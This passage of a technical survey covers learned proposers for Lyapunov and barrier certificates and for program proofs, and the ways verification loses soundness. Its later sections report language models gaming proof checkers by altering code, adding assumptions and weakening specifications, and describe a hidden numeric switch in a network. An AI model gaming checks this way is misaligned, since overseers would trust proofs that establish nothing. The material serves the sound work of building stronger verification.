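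dV/dt = −[x₁² + 2x₂² + x₁²x₂² + x₁²(1 − x₂)²] / (1 + x₁²)

The terms in the bracket are never negative, and they are all zero only at the equilibrium. This one line covers the whole plane, including the states next to the equilibrium, where box-by-box checks fail. A person can confirm it by reading it, and Lean can also check it, but coming up with the logarithm is hard.

### Generating solved problems backwards

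Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to read a system's equations and write a Lyapunov function. Training needs solved examples, and no general method for solving such systems exists. They therefore chose the answer first and built a system around it:

1. Generate a random V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and unbounded far away.
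2. Start with −∇V, the direction in which V falls fastest, and multiply each component by a random non-negative function.
3. Add random multiples of vectors perpendicular to ∇V. Motion in these directions does not change V.
4. Simplify the equations, which hides how they arose.

If V = x₁² + x₂², then −∇V is (−2x₁, −2x₂), and (−x₂, x₁) is perpendicular to it. Adding x₁ times this perpendicular vector to −∇V gives the system ẋ₁ = −2x₁ − x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = −2x₂ + x₁², for which dV/dt = −4x₁² − 4x₂². The transformer is given only the two equations for ẋ₁ and ẋ₂.

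A model trained this way might only learn to undo the generator, so Alfarano and colleagues also tested it on random polynomial systems that a sum-of-squares solver had solved. With 50 guesses per system, the model solved 73% of them. Adding 300 solver-generated examples to the million in the training set raised this to 83%.

They then tried random systems with no known answer, after discarding those that a simple test showed to be unstable. The best models found Lyapunov functions for 11.8% of polynomial systems with two or three equations, where a sum-of-squares tool found them for 1.1%, and for 12.7% of non-polynomial systems. Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so these rates could be close to the maximum or far below it. For non-polynomial systems, the solver check covers only a ball around the equilibrium, so it does not prove the global claim in the paper's title.

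Answers that pass the checks can also be used as training data. When Alfarano and colleagues added 1,000 verified answers to the training set, the model's success rate on new polynomial systems of the smaller kind rose from 11.7% to 13.5%.

### Separating the terms from the numbers

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, use reinforcement learning instead. A transformer generates formulas, and a falsifier looks for states that violate the conditions. Training favours the best candidates in each batch over a good average, which makes sense because one valid formula is enough. Zou and colleagues report results on systems with up to ten dimensions. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) objects that such methods search only locally, and proposes a branch-and-bound search over formulas. This search fits the formulas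 to data from sampled runs, so its candidates need a separate check too.

A model that writes a complete formula has to get both the terms and their coefficients right. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, ask the model only for the terms, such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². For the candidate

V = c₁x₁² + c₂x₁x₂ + c₃x₂²

both V and dV/dt are linear in the unknown coefficients at any fixed state. The conditions at up to 2,000 sampled states therefore become linear inequalities, and convex optimisation can find coefficients that meet them, or come close. A validation step then examines the rounded formula over the whole region.

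The change roughly doubled the number of accepted systems, out of 600, for each of three proposers:

| Proposer | Complete formula | Terms only |
|---|---|---|
| Alfarano and colleagues' transformer | 141 | 263 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model | 64 | 126 |
| Qwen3.5-2B after training on known examples | 153 | 297 |

So these models often chose suitable terms but the wrong numbers. With further training and a local search that adds, removes or swaps terms, the total reached 326. Of 109 systems from the control literature, SLyM had 92 accepted and the sum-of-squares tool SOSTOOLS had 68. Fu and colleagues combine interval and SMT checks with sampling and numerical searches for violations, and do not count the proofs separately, so "accepted" does not always mean proved.

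Some of the formulas are much simpler than the published ones. For one system, the published Lyapunov function has eight terms, with coefficients such as 3.421 and 0.45219, while SLyM found x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂². Both meet the conditions on the same disc, although the simpler function may certify a smaller region of attraction inside it.

### BarrierBench

General-purpose language models can attempt the task without special training. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) collected 100 safety problems with one to eight variables in *BarrierBench*; 68 of the problems also need a controller. Their system prompts the model for a barrier function, using a similar solved problem as an example. It tests the answer at 5,000 sampled states and, if none violates the conditions, passes the answer to an SMT solver. After a failure, the model receives the violated conditions and the counterexamples. It changes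 only coefficients in the first two refinements and may change the terms in the next two. If these also fail, it starts again with a new formula, for up to five rounds.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 problems with a single prompt and 90 with the full system, while ChatGPT-4o solved 17 and 46. The full system allows up to 25 candidates per problem, so the gain comes partly from extra attempts. Taheri and colleagues did not test 25 independent prompts for comparison. The effect of the solved examples is easier to isolate. With them, Claude's first candidate was correct on 49 problems, eight more than with the single prompt.

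Even this gain may depend on how similar the problems are to each other. When Cao and colleagues later selected problems for their own benchmark, they kept 32 of the 100. They judged most of the others structurally redundant, for example because the controller cancels the difficult terms or some variables are irrelevant. In one four-variable problem that Taheri and colleagues print, the last two variables decay to zero and do not affect the first two.

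### How LLM2Cert searches and proves

LLM2Cert, the system of Cao and colleagues, adds Lean to this loop. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and works as follows:

1. The model proposes a certificate and, if necessary, a control law. Software derives the proof obligations, then freezes them and the candidate.
2. A quick screening evaluates the obligations at sampled states. A violation rejects the candidate and goes back to the model as a counterexample.
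3. A router sends each remaining obligation either to the SMT solvers, with 30 seconds each, or straight to Lean.
4. "Unsat" settles an obligation, and "sat" rejects the candidate. If the solvers time out or answer only "delta-sat", the obligation goes to Lean.
5. The model writes a Lean proof and may revise it for up to six rounds or 15 minutes.
6. If an obligation stays open, the model learns what went wrong and proposes a new certificate. It may propose five in total, within 40 minutes.

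The rule that the model may write only the body of a proof matters most when a proof keeps failing, because weakening the statement would otherwise be the easiest fix. Under this rule, the model can only write a better proof or propose a new candidate, which must meet all the original requirements.

The earlier example with the barrier function h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² shows the whole process. The system is

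- ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₀
- ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

with u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). Runs start within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). All four obligations went to solvers first. cvc5 confirmed the limits on the control inputs, and Z3 confirmed the signs of h on the starting and unsafe states. The last obligation, that h increases wherever it is zero, contains the cosine. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines, dReal needs bounded variables and the state space here is the whole plane, and cvc5 timed out.

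The Lean proof starts from the identity

dh/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

Where h = 0, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so neither square exceeds 1. The first two terms are therefore at least x₁² and x₂² respectively, and their sum is at least 1. The third term is at least −0.7, because the absolute values of its bracket and of x₁x₂ are at most 1.4 and 0.5. The last term is non-negative because a cosine is never below −1. Therefore dh/dt is at least 0.3.

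The model's first version of this proof cited a lemma name that Lean could not find, and the second applied a lemma incorrectly, but Lean accepted the third. The argument is short and uses only one fact about the cosine, yet the only solver that could accept the query did not finish within 30 seconds.

### What the solvers, Lean and the feedback contribute

Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 problems, of which 80 come from the literature, 11 are extended versions of published systems, and 14 are new:

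| Configuration | Literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |

A single proposal with both kinds of verifier did better than repeated proposals with either kind alone. However, Cao and colleagues got the 63 by counting the successes in the full run that had needed no feedback, not by running a separate experiment. As with BarrierBench, the comparison cannot separate the benefit of feedback from that of extra attempts.

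They also gave the 81 accepted certificates to each kind of verifier separately, with 15 minutes per obligation. Solvers verified all 41 certificates for polynomial systems, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean verified 30 of the polynomial certificates and 34 of the others, typically in eight to eleven minutes. Extra time hardly helped the solvers, which verified 58 certificates with 30 seconds per obligation and 59 with 15 minutes. Lean therefore adds verified certificates only for systems with functions such as sines and exponentials.

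The router seems to matter little. In the full run, 43 obligations went to Lean. The router sent 19 of these there directly, although they could have gone to a solver first, and solvers later closed 17 of the 19 within 30 seconds. Always trying solvers first would have verified 80 of the 81 certificates and sent only 26 obligations to Lean.

Feedback on failed Lean proofs has stronger evidence behind it. Cao and colleagues took 26 failed first attempts and let the model continue from each under three conditions, with 15 minutes per obligation:

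| What the model receives | Proofs repaired |
|---|---|
| Only the fact that the proof failed | 1 of 26 |
| Lean's unprocessed error messages | 17 of 26 |
| The type of error, its location, the remaining goal and, for unknown names, similar lemmas | 21 of 26 |

Most of the gain came from showing the model the error messages, and the structured version added four proofs. Counterexamples helped much less in the earlier experiments on loop invariants, where GPT-4o repaired only 16% of its mistakes. The model here is much newer, which may explain part of the difference. A Lean error also identifies the faulty line of a proof whose goal is usually true, whereas a counterexample shows only that a formula is wrong.

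LLM2Cert failed to solve 24 problems. On ten of them, a Lean call or the whole run exceeded its time limit, and on another six, LLM2Cert produced no readable candidate in time. A longer time limit might therefore raise its score.

### A benchmark made by the system's developers

Cao and colleagues built the benchmark, DynaCertBench, themselves. They argue that researchers had fitted earlier test problems to what their solvers could handle. Most of those problems had few variables, polynomial equations and small bounded regions. Researchers had also weakened the questions by leaving out a ball around the equilibrium, replacing sines with polynomial approximations or accepting "delta-sat".

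One of the older problems supports the charge:

ẋ₁ = −x₁³ + x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂

The original paper verified stability only for states at a distance between 0.01 and 10 from the equilibrium. The method, rather than the system, made it necessary to exclude the states closer than 0.01, since V = x₁² + x₂² gives dV/dt = −2x₁⁴ − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. In this and similar problems, DynaCertBench adds back the excluded ball around the equilibrium.

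Cao and colleagues started with 233 published problems and discarded 153 as duplicates, close variants, redundant or out of scope. This left only seven of the 29 problems with at least five variables, so they added 18 more of that size among the extended and new problems.

The new benchmark could also favour its makers' system, since they chose which problems to keep and wrote the new ones. Five earlier tools provide some outside comparison. Of the 51 problems that at least one of them supports, the five together verified 19 by their own standards, and 11 of those passed a strict recheck. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 but missed two that the earlier tools had verified.

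Many of the literature problems were published with a certificate, in papers that GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen in training. LLM2Cert solved 83% of the literature problems and 57% of the new ones. The new problems have five to ten variables and include no polynomial systems, so the rate may be lower because they are harder, less familiar to the model, or both.

The score also does not reflect how much each certificate guarantees. Thirteen problems require a set of states that the system never leaves and that avoids the unsafe states. Any such set counts if it is non-empty, so a tiny disc around a stable equilibrium would pass, although an engineer would usually want the largest set possible.

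## How soundness has been lost in checking control certificates

A published certificate can prove less than its authors claim. Take V(x) = x² for the system ẋ = −x + x³, which converges to zero from any starting point between −1 and 1.

- The claim that V decreases wherever 0 < |x| ≤ 1.001 is false, although a check on sampled states may accept it.
- The claim that V decreases wherever 0.01 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9 is true, but it is weaker than convergence to zero.
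- The claim that V decreases wherever 0 < |x| ≤ 0.9 is also true, but dReal would answer "delta-sat", which leaves it open.

A verifier is unsound only if it accepts a false claim, but a paper misleads users just as badly if it presents verification of a weaker claim as verification of the full one.

### Rechecking five tools

Cao and colleagues ran each of five earlier tools on the DynaCertBench problems it supports. They then rechecked the accepted certificates under the exact conditions, without the tools' tolerances and exclusions.

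| Tool | Systems tried | Verified under its own conditions | Accepted under exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial search with Z3 | 8 | 0 | – |
| Fossil 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Linear bounds (Vertovec and colleagues) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning (Zou and colleagues) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| SynNLF (polynomial networks) | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| At least one tool | 51 | 19 | 11 |

Eight certificates did not pass. Four came from SynNLF. The other four ended in "delta-sat", and by elimination these must be the three from Fossil and the one from Zou and colleagues.

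None of this shows that a certificate is false. On a region that includes the equilibrium, dReal would return "delta-sat" even for a valid Lyapunov function. Zou and colleagues had avoided this by excluding a ball of radius e⁻³ (about 0.05) around the equilibrium.

SynNLF's four failures are also hard to interpret. It searches for sums of squares with a floating-point solver, and failing to find one does not refute the claim being checked. Cao and colleagues treat such results as inconclusive. The solver can also accept a false claim, such as that x² − 2x + 0.9999999 is never negative. This polynomial equals (x − 1)² − 10⁻⁷, so it is negative at x = 1. Its Gram matrix has an eigenvalue of about −5 × 10⁻⁸, which a solver accurate to six decimal places cannot distinguish from zero.

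Loosening the certificate's own conditions is more dangerous than allowing a tolerance in dReal's query. Suppose a check accepts any V with dV/dt ≤ 0.0005. For ẋ = 0.01x and V(x) = x², dV/dt is 0.02x², so V passes the check for every |x| ≤ 0.15, even though every run that starts away from zero moves farther from it.

### What remains when a ball is left out

Most of the stability problems that Cao and colleagues took from the literature originally left out a ball around the equilibrium, with a radius of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. To see what such a proof still establishes, suppose that V decreases at every state of a closed and bounded set {x : V(x) ≤ k}, except perhaps within distance ε of the equilibrium. Let M be the largest value of V in the ball of radius ε, and suppose that M is below k. Then, for any number M′ between M and k,

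- every run that starts with V ≤ k reaches the set V ≤ M′ in finite time;
- it never leaves that set again.

The proof does not show that the equilibrium is stable, let alone that runs converge to it.

The set V ≤ M can be much larger than the ball. Consider

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 2x₁²x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂

with V(x) = ln(1 + x₁²) + 100x₂². In the ball of radius 0.1, V reaches 1, at x₂ = ±0.1. But the set V ≤ 1 extends to x₁ = ±1.31, so the proof allows a run to end up 13 times as far from the equilibrium as the radius suggests.

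The full claim may also be false. For ẋ = 0.00005x − x³, V(x) = x² decreases wherever |x| ≥ 0.01, but the equilibrium at zero is unstable, and trajectories that start near it settle at about ±0.007. An engineer might accept an error of that size, but the theorem should then state only that the final error is small, not that the system converges to zero.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) overlooked this difference in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties*. They use dReal to search for violations of dV/dt ≤ −κ‖x‖² outside a small ball, and if it finds none, they call the condition certified on the whole set V ≤ c. The example just given passes their query with κ = 0.0001 but violates the condition near zero. Their conclusion that runs cannot leave the set still holds, because it depends only on behavior at the set's boundary, which lies outside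 the ball. The argument about linear approximations from the earlier section on continuous regions can often cover the inside of the ball.

### Regions that runs can leave

The function V above also shows why a decrease throughout a region does not make the region safe to start in. Differentiating gives

dV/dt = −2[(x₁ − x₁²x₂)² + x₂²(100 + 100x₁² − x₁⁴)] / (1 + x₁²)

This is negative at every state with |x₁| ≤ 10 except the equilibrium. But the run starting at (1, 1) grows without limit, as the earlier switched-system example showed for the same equations.

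The usual remedy is to verify the decrease throughout a box B, find the smallest value m of V on the boundary of B, and claim only the states in B with V < m. For the box |x₁| ≤ 10, |x₂| ≤ 10, m is ln 101, or about 4.6, and V(1, 1) is about 100.7, so the claim correctly leaves out the escaping run.

Yang and colleagues attribute this method to *Neural Lyapunov Control* and two later papers. They object that it checks more states than necessary and certifies a smaller region, and that this region "is not guaranteed to be invariant". Their own condition, described earlier, also checks that every state in B with V < ρ has its next state in B.

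The objection about invariance does not apply in continuous time, the setting of *Neural Lyapunov Control*, because a run that starts with V < m could leave the box only by crossing its boundary, where V is too high for the run to reach.

In discrete time a run can jump over the boundary, so the argument relies on the map f from one state to the next being continuous, as Yang and colleagues assume. Let C be the connected piece of the claimed region that contains the equilibrium. Then f maps C to a connected set that also contains the equilibrium. If any of this new set lay outside the box, some of it would lie on the box's boundary, where V is at least m. That is impossible, because V is below m on C and does not increase in one step. The new set therefore stays in the part of the box where V < m, and since it is connected and contains the equilibrium, it stays in C.

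A failure therefore needs a separate piece or a discontinuous map. Here is one with a separate piece, for the box −3 ≤ x ≤ 3, with straight lines between the listed values:

| x | −5 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(x) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| f(x) | −5 | −1.5 | 0 | −3 | −5 | −5 |

V at least halves in every step that starts in the box. Its smallest value on the boundary is 3, so the two-step method certifies all states with V < 3, namely those between −3 and 0.5 and those between 1.75 and 2.25. But a run that starts at 2 jumps to −5 and stays there. If f may be discontinuous, the same failure can occur without the second interval. A map that sends −2.5 to −5 would also pass the check, since V falls from 2.5 to 1.

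ρ = 3 fails Yang and colleagues' condition because f(2) lies outside the box. ρ = 2 satisfies it and certifies the states between −2 and ⅓. The criticism is therefore correct for discrete time, but the failure requires V to be low somewhere outside the box. That cannot happen with a quadratic V, which rises along every straight line away from the equilibrium, but it can with a neural V, so the extra check is worth having.

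Even with DynaCertBench's exact conditions, the safety theorem covers a run only until it leaves the domain. For example, runs of the system ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ circle the origin. In this example, the domain is x₁ ≥ 0.1, the run starts at (1, 0), and the unsafe set is the disc of radius 0.1 around (0.6, −0.8). The barrier function x₂ + 0.5, with positive values as the safe side, meets every condition. But the run leaves the domain at the top, goes round the left side, comes back in and enters the disc. Cao and colleagues state this restriction on the theorem, and users can remove it by declaring everything outside the domain unsafe.

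Another gap, which seems unintended, is that three of the listed stability problems cover only the part of a ball where all variables are non-negative. The equilibrium is at the corner of this set, but the theorem on Lyapunov functions requires the conditions to hold in a full neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In one of the three, a run from (0, 1, 0) leaves the set immediately because ẋ₃ = −1.5 there. The equilibrium is stable, but a function that meets the conditions only in that corner does not prove it.

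### Rounding

So far we have assumed exact arithmetic. Rounding can cause errors in both the verifier's calculations and the software that runs the network. Most of the evidence for these errors comes from image classifiers, where the property being verified is robustness, which requires that no small change to an image changes the network's answer.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could barely prove it robust, used the verifier to find the most harmful permitted change, and then altered pixels at random by about 10⁻⁷. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same network operations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently, although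 MIPVerify had proved that none existed.

A verifier can handle its own rounding correctly and still miss errors caused by rounding in the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the usual soundness theorems describe an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network's output can differ from the ideal network's by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, but it is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They built this sum into a classifier as a hidden switch. The classifier was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other, and every verifier they tested missed the switch.

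Ordinary bugs can do as much damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier in Dafny, proved it correct, and in the process found two bugs and a rounding flaw in an earlier, unverified certifier. Both programs bound how fast the network's scores can change, then check that the winning score leads by enough. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which hardly affects the true rate of change. The old certifier then computed far too small a rate. They found adversarial images for 8,682 test images that it had certified.

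One robustness certifier uses exact fractions, but its proof assumes a network that does not round. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to its certificates when the network ran in 32-bit arithmetic. For normally trained networks, the counterexamples were limited to input changes of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a search at the usual distances found none. Murray then added huge biases to one layer and cancelled them in the next. The altered network for handwritten digits kept 98.33% accuracy, but 24 of its 9,549 certified test images had counterexamples at the usual distance.

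### What carries over to control

None of these attacks targeted a Lyapunov or barrier function V. V normally exists only inside the proof, so its rounding matters only to the verifier, whereas the controller runs on the machine.

Rounding errors in the verifier are most dangerous where the margin is small. If the verifier computes an upper bound of −0.1 on dV/dt, the true bound is probably negative too, but if it computes −10⁻⁹, the true bound might not be. Near an equilibrium the margin shrinks to zero. Loose bounds give some accidental protection. CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, certified none of the borderline images of handwritten digits that MIPVerify had wrongly certified, and Jia and Rinard could make it fail only by designing a network for the purpose. But loose bounds give little protection if the proposer is optimised to get candidates accepted.

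One can treat rounding in the controller as a disturbance, like w in the earlier example x′ = x/2 + w. If the rounding error is at most 10⁻⁶, runs end up within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of zero instead of converging exactly. This weaker claim is harmless, but it needs a proven bound on w. Murray's biases increased the rounding error by a factor of about a million without changing the ideal network much. An error of 1 would allow the state to stay 2 units from zero. A hidden switch could do more harm by reversing the controller's output on the deployed machine.

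### Remedies

With directed rounding, a verifier rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. In the example with 2²⁴, the upper bound becomes 2 instead of 0, which is loose but safe. This accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation. According to Szász and colleagues, bounds that also cover the deployed network must follow the deployment's order of operations, precision and rounding rules, and many parallel systems have no fixed order.

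A safety margin alone does not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard warn against proving robustness for changes up to 0.1 and then claiming it only up to 0.09999, because an unsound verifier's error can be larger than the difference. They suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes, coarse enough that rounding to the nearest multiple removes all numerical error.

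Verifying the deployed C code directly would avoid the mismatch, but current tools are not ready for it. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight program verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, 11% of the verdicts were correct and 3% were wrong. One test concerned the function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases over the real numbers but in 32-bit arithmetic falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to a slightly lower value at x = 15.0000029.

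An exact recheck is often more practical for control certificates. A numerical solver can propose a sum of squares, and a program can then round the coefficients to fractions and check the identity exactly. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that did this for Lyapunov functions in the proof assistant Minlog. A branch-and-bound verifier could similarly output its boxes and the bound for each, so that a small program could confirm that the boxes cover the region and recompute every bound with directed rounding.

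Murray's remedy bounds how far rounding can move the network's scores and requires the winning score to lead by that much more. He proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, taking some standard facts about matrix norms as axioms. The program that applies the theory is unverified Python, so a bug could still make it certify a network that is not robust.

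## How soundness has been lost in program verification with learned proposers

### Integers that wrap round

Programs that use only integers have no rounding errors, but the integers in a proof can still differ from those in the machine. As noted at the start, the running program does reach 700 if x is a 32-bit integer that wraps round. If x is unsigned, every wrap subtracts 2³² from it, and since 2³² leaves remainder 4 on division by 7, the remainder of x changes each time:

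| Wraps so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of x | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The sixth wrap takes x to 0, and a hundred steps later x is 700, which gives the earlier total of 3,681,400,639 additions:

3 + 7 × 3,681,400,639 = 700 + 6 × 2³²

An ordinary computer can do that many additions in seconds, so testing could refute a property that has been correctly proved over unlimited integers. A solver can also find the error if the consecution query uses 32-bit numbers. The only counterexample is the pair (4,294,967,295, 6), whose states leave remainders 3 and 6 when divided by 7. Whether `x % 7 == 3` is a valid invariant therefore depends on the kind of integer the verifier uses.

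Several systems described earlier model a program's bounded integers as unbounded. νTerm does this for Java loops and LimICE for C programs. VerIbmc also lacks an overflow check, which its developers list as a limitation. In *Quokka*, Wei and colleagues assume that the verifier's conclusive answers are correct for the C program, but this assumption would be false if the verifier ignored overflow.

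Dafny's integers are unlimited too, but the language defines them that way, so a Dafny proof matches the Dafny program. A mismatch can arise when somebody translates the program into another language. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, uses unlimited integers in specifications and Rust's machine integers in code, so a proof has to deal with overflow. This probably makes proofs harder to find. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and had them write both the program and its proof. The models together solved 82% of the Dafny tasks but only 44% of the Verus tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded. Bursuc and colleagues name overflow as one likely reason for the difference.

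### Proposals that change the program

A proposer that can change the program can make a false property true, as in the earlier example where `x = 3` inside the loop kept x from ever reaching 710. Wei and colleagues forbid operators with such side effects. They also require each answer to have a fixed format and to name one of the program's loop headers, and they leave other malformed answers to the C parser and the verifier. The parser and verifier can't be relied on to catch side effects, because an assignment is well-formed C.

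The risk is greater if the model returns the whole program with annotations added, as earlier Dafny systems required. In the case from Banerjee and colleagues where a model replaced `b := a + 1` with `b := a`, the model's invariant was a ≤ b ≤ n. With the original line, the invariant holds at the start only if a < n, but with the altered line a ≤ n is enough. The edit made initiation easier to prove by changing the program being verified. Banerjee and colleagues say that earlier checks missed some edits of this kind and that cheating inflated earlier success rates, though they don't say by how much.

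One check uses Dafny's parser to strip the annotations from the model's answer and requires the rest to match the original program exactly. Cruder ways of stripping annotations can break programs by accident. In DafnyBench, ad hoc removal of annotations from published programs left 70 of the 782 unable to compile.

### Assumptions in place of proofs

Dafny, Verus and Lean all let an author declare a fact without proving it. This is useful for facts about hardware or libraries outside the verified code. But if a proposer adds the assumption x ≠ 700 before the final check in the running example, the verifier accepts the property without any invariant. It would accept the false claim about 710 in the same way. The assumption "false" is stronger still, because every statement follows from it.

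A reader can overlook assumptions even when nobody hides them. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to write Verus proofs for a doubly linked list, reducing the number of assumptions from 75 to 11 over several rounds. Verus then reported "45 verified, 0 errors", although the 11 remaining assumptions were unproved. All of them concern the link between the chain of pointers and the abstract list that the specification describes. Much of the list's correctness depends on that link, so Verus's summary suggests more than the proof establishes.

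Models also add assumptions when the task is to prove the property in full. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) presents VeruSyn, a method that produced 6.9 million verified Rust programs as training data for a proof-writing model. Models, especially smaller ones, often got Verus to report success without proving the property. They most often changed the specification. In one example, a model turned the postconditions into preconditions, so the function only had to guarantee what its callers already guaranteed. In another, a model assumed the postcondition near the end of the function.

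The VeruSyn paper doesn't report how often cheating occurred, but it says that without a filter a model will cheat more and more as training continues. This is to be expected, because training on every accepted proof reinforces any cheat the verifier accepts.

The filter also matters for VeruSyn's results. The evaluation counts a task as solved if any of up to 600 attempts passes, on the grounds that Verus never accepts a wrong proof, but by the paper's account this is true only after filtering. With so many attempts, even a trick that rarely got past the filter could raise the reported success rate.

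To detect changed specifications, the filter computes a 128-bit hash of each part of a specification and combines the hashes with the symbol "|". If the symbol means concatenation, the comparison works. But in many programming languages it means bitwise OR, which sets a bit of the result to 1 if that bit is 1 in any of the inputs. A specification with 15 distinct parts would then almost always produce 128 ones, regardless of its content, and the filter would miss most changes. The published pseudocode does not specify which meaning applies.

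Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, give some figures for altered tasks. They translated specifications of distributed systems from the language TLA+ into Verus and had language models prove properties of them. They also tested eleven models on VerusBench, a set of 150 small Rust functions, with three attempts per task. They then examined the tasks on which a model had failed all three times:

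| Tasks | What the model returns | Failed attempts that Verus accepted, but with altered code or specification |
|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | the whole file | 5% |
| Translated systems | only the body of the proof | at most 1% |

Preventing the model from editing the rest of the file probably helps, but the two sets of tasks also differ in length and difficulty. Strelbytska and colleagues do not report a separate rate for added assumptions.

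On VerusBench the rate was highest for fairly capable models, at 27% for GPT-5.6-terra and 24% for Grok-4.5, and only 1% and 2% for the two weakest. This is consistent with the VeruSyn paper's observation about small models, because an altered task counts here only if Verus accepts the answer, and most of the weakest models' final answers contained syntax errors.

The usual defence is to keep the statement being proved unchanged and reject new assumptions. Strelbytska and colleagues compare the parsed files and require all specifications, definitions and executable code to stay the same. A separate check rejects any assumption that was not in the original task, even if the model has renamed it or hidden it in a macro. Bursuc and colleagues insert the model's text into a fixed template and search it for known ways round the checker, including some they first saw in their own experiments. They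 also prepared for a model opening a comment in one block and closing it in another, which would comment out the specification in between, but no model did this.

A proposer can prove a false claim without adding assumptions if those already in the task are false or contradict one another. Rejecting new assumptions doesn't prevent this.

### Proofs of too little

A proof can be complete and contain no assumptions, yet establish almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 samples for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The accepted samples divide as follows:

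| What the accepted program contains | Share |
|---|---|
| No postcondition | 94.7% |
| A postcondition, but no reference to the separate specification | 3.4% |
| A postcondition that names a predicate or function from the specification | 1.9% |

Without a postcondition, Dafny still proves properties such as termination, but nothing general about the program's result. The model was not cheating, since the example in its prompt had no postcondition either. That example listed the expected outputs for particular inputs, but Dafny assumes these are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

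Vempaty and colleagues caution that a proof isn't necessarily vacuous just because it doesn't refer to a named predicate. A postcondition such as r = 2x can fully specify the result without one, and naming a predicate adds nothing if the predicate is always true. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of meaningful proofs. A safer claim is that only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any explicit postcondition.

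Their test results also show that programs Dafny accepted were often incorrect. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 samples, but only 1,270 samples passed HumanEval+, a stricter set of tests for the same tasks, so at least 355 accepted programs failed.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, some fully verified programs still failed hidden tests:

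| Problems | Fully verified | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

A weak specification is one possible cause. For example, if the task is to return the largest number in a list but the specification only requires a result of at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes verification. Vempaty and colleagues note that errors in the translation to Rust, in the testing software or in the tests themselves could also explain some failures.

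Test failures may also understate the problem, because a correct program can have a weak specification. Vempaty and colleagues checked the specifications of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that had passed the hidden tests. They turned each postcondition into runnable code to see whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones, and they checked whether the preconditions were equivalent to the intended ones. Only 535 programs, or 41%, passed every check, so for many programs that had passed the tests, the theorem proved was not the intended one.

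Bursuc and colleagues found fewer flaws when they read accepted answers by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. They read at most about 125 answers, five for each combination of language and problem source, so the percentages are imprecise. Reading only accepted answers also probably raised the share of weak specifications, because those are easier to satisfy.

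Contradictory requirements can also make a proof vacuous. If the starting condition of the running example were "x = 3 and x = 4", the formula "false" would meet all three obligations and prove any property. Strelbytska and colleagues found a similar mistake in a public TLA+ specification of a leader election protocol. The property was that two computers never lead in the same term.

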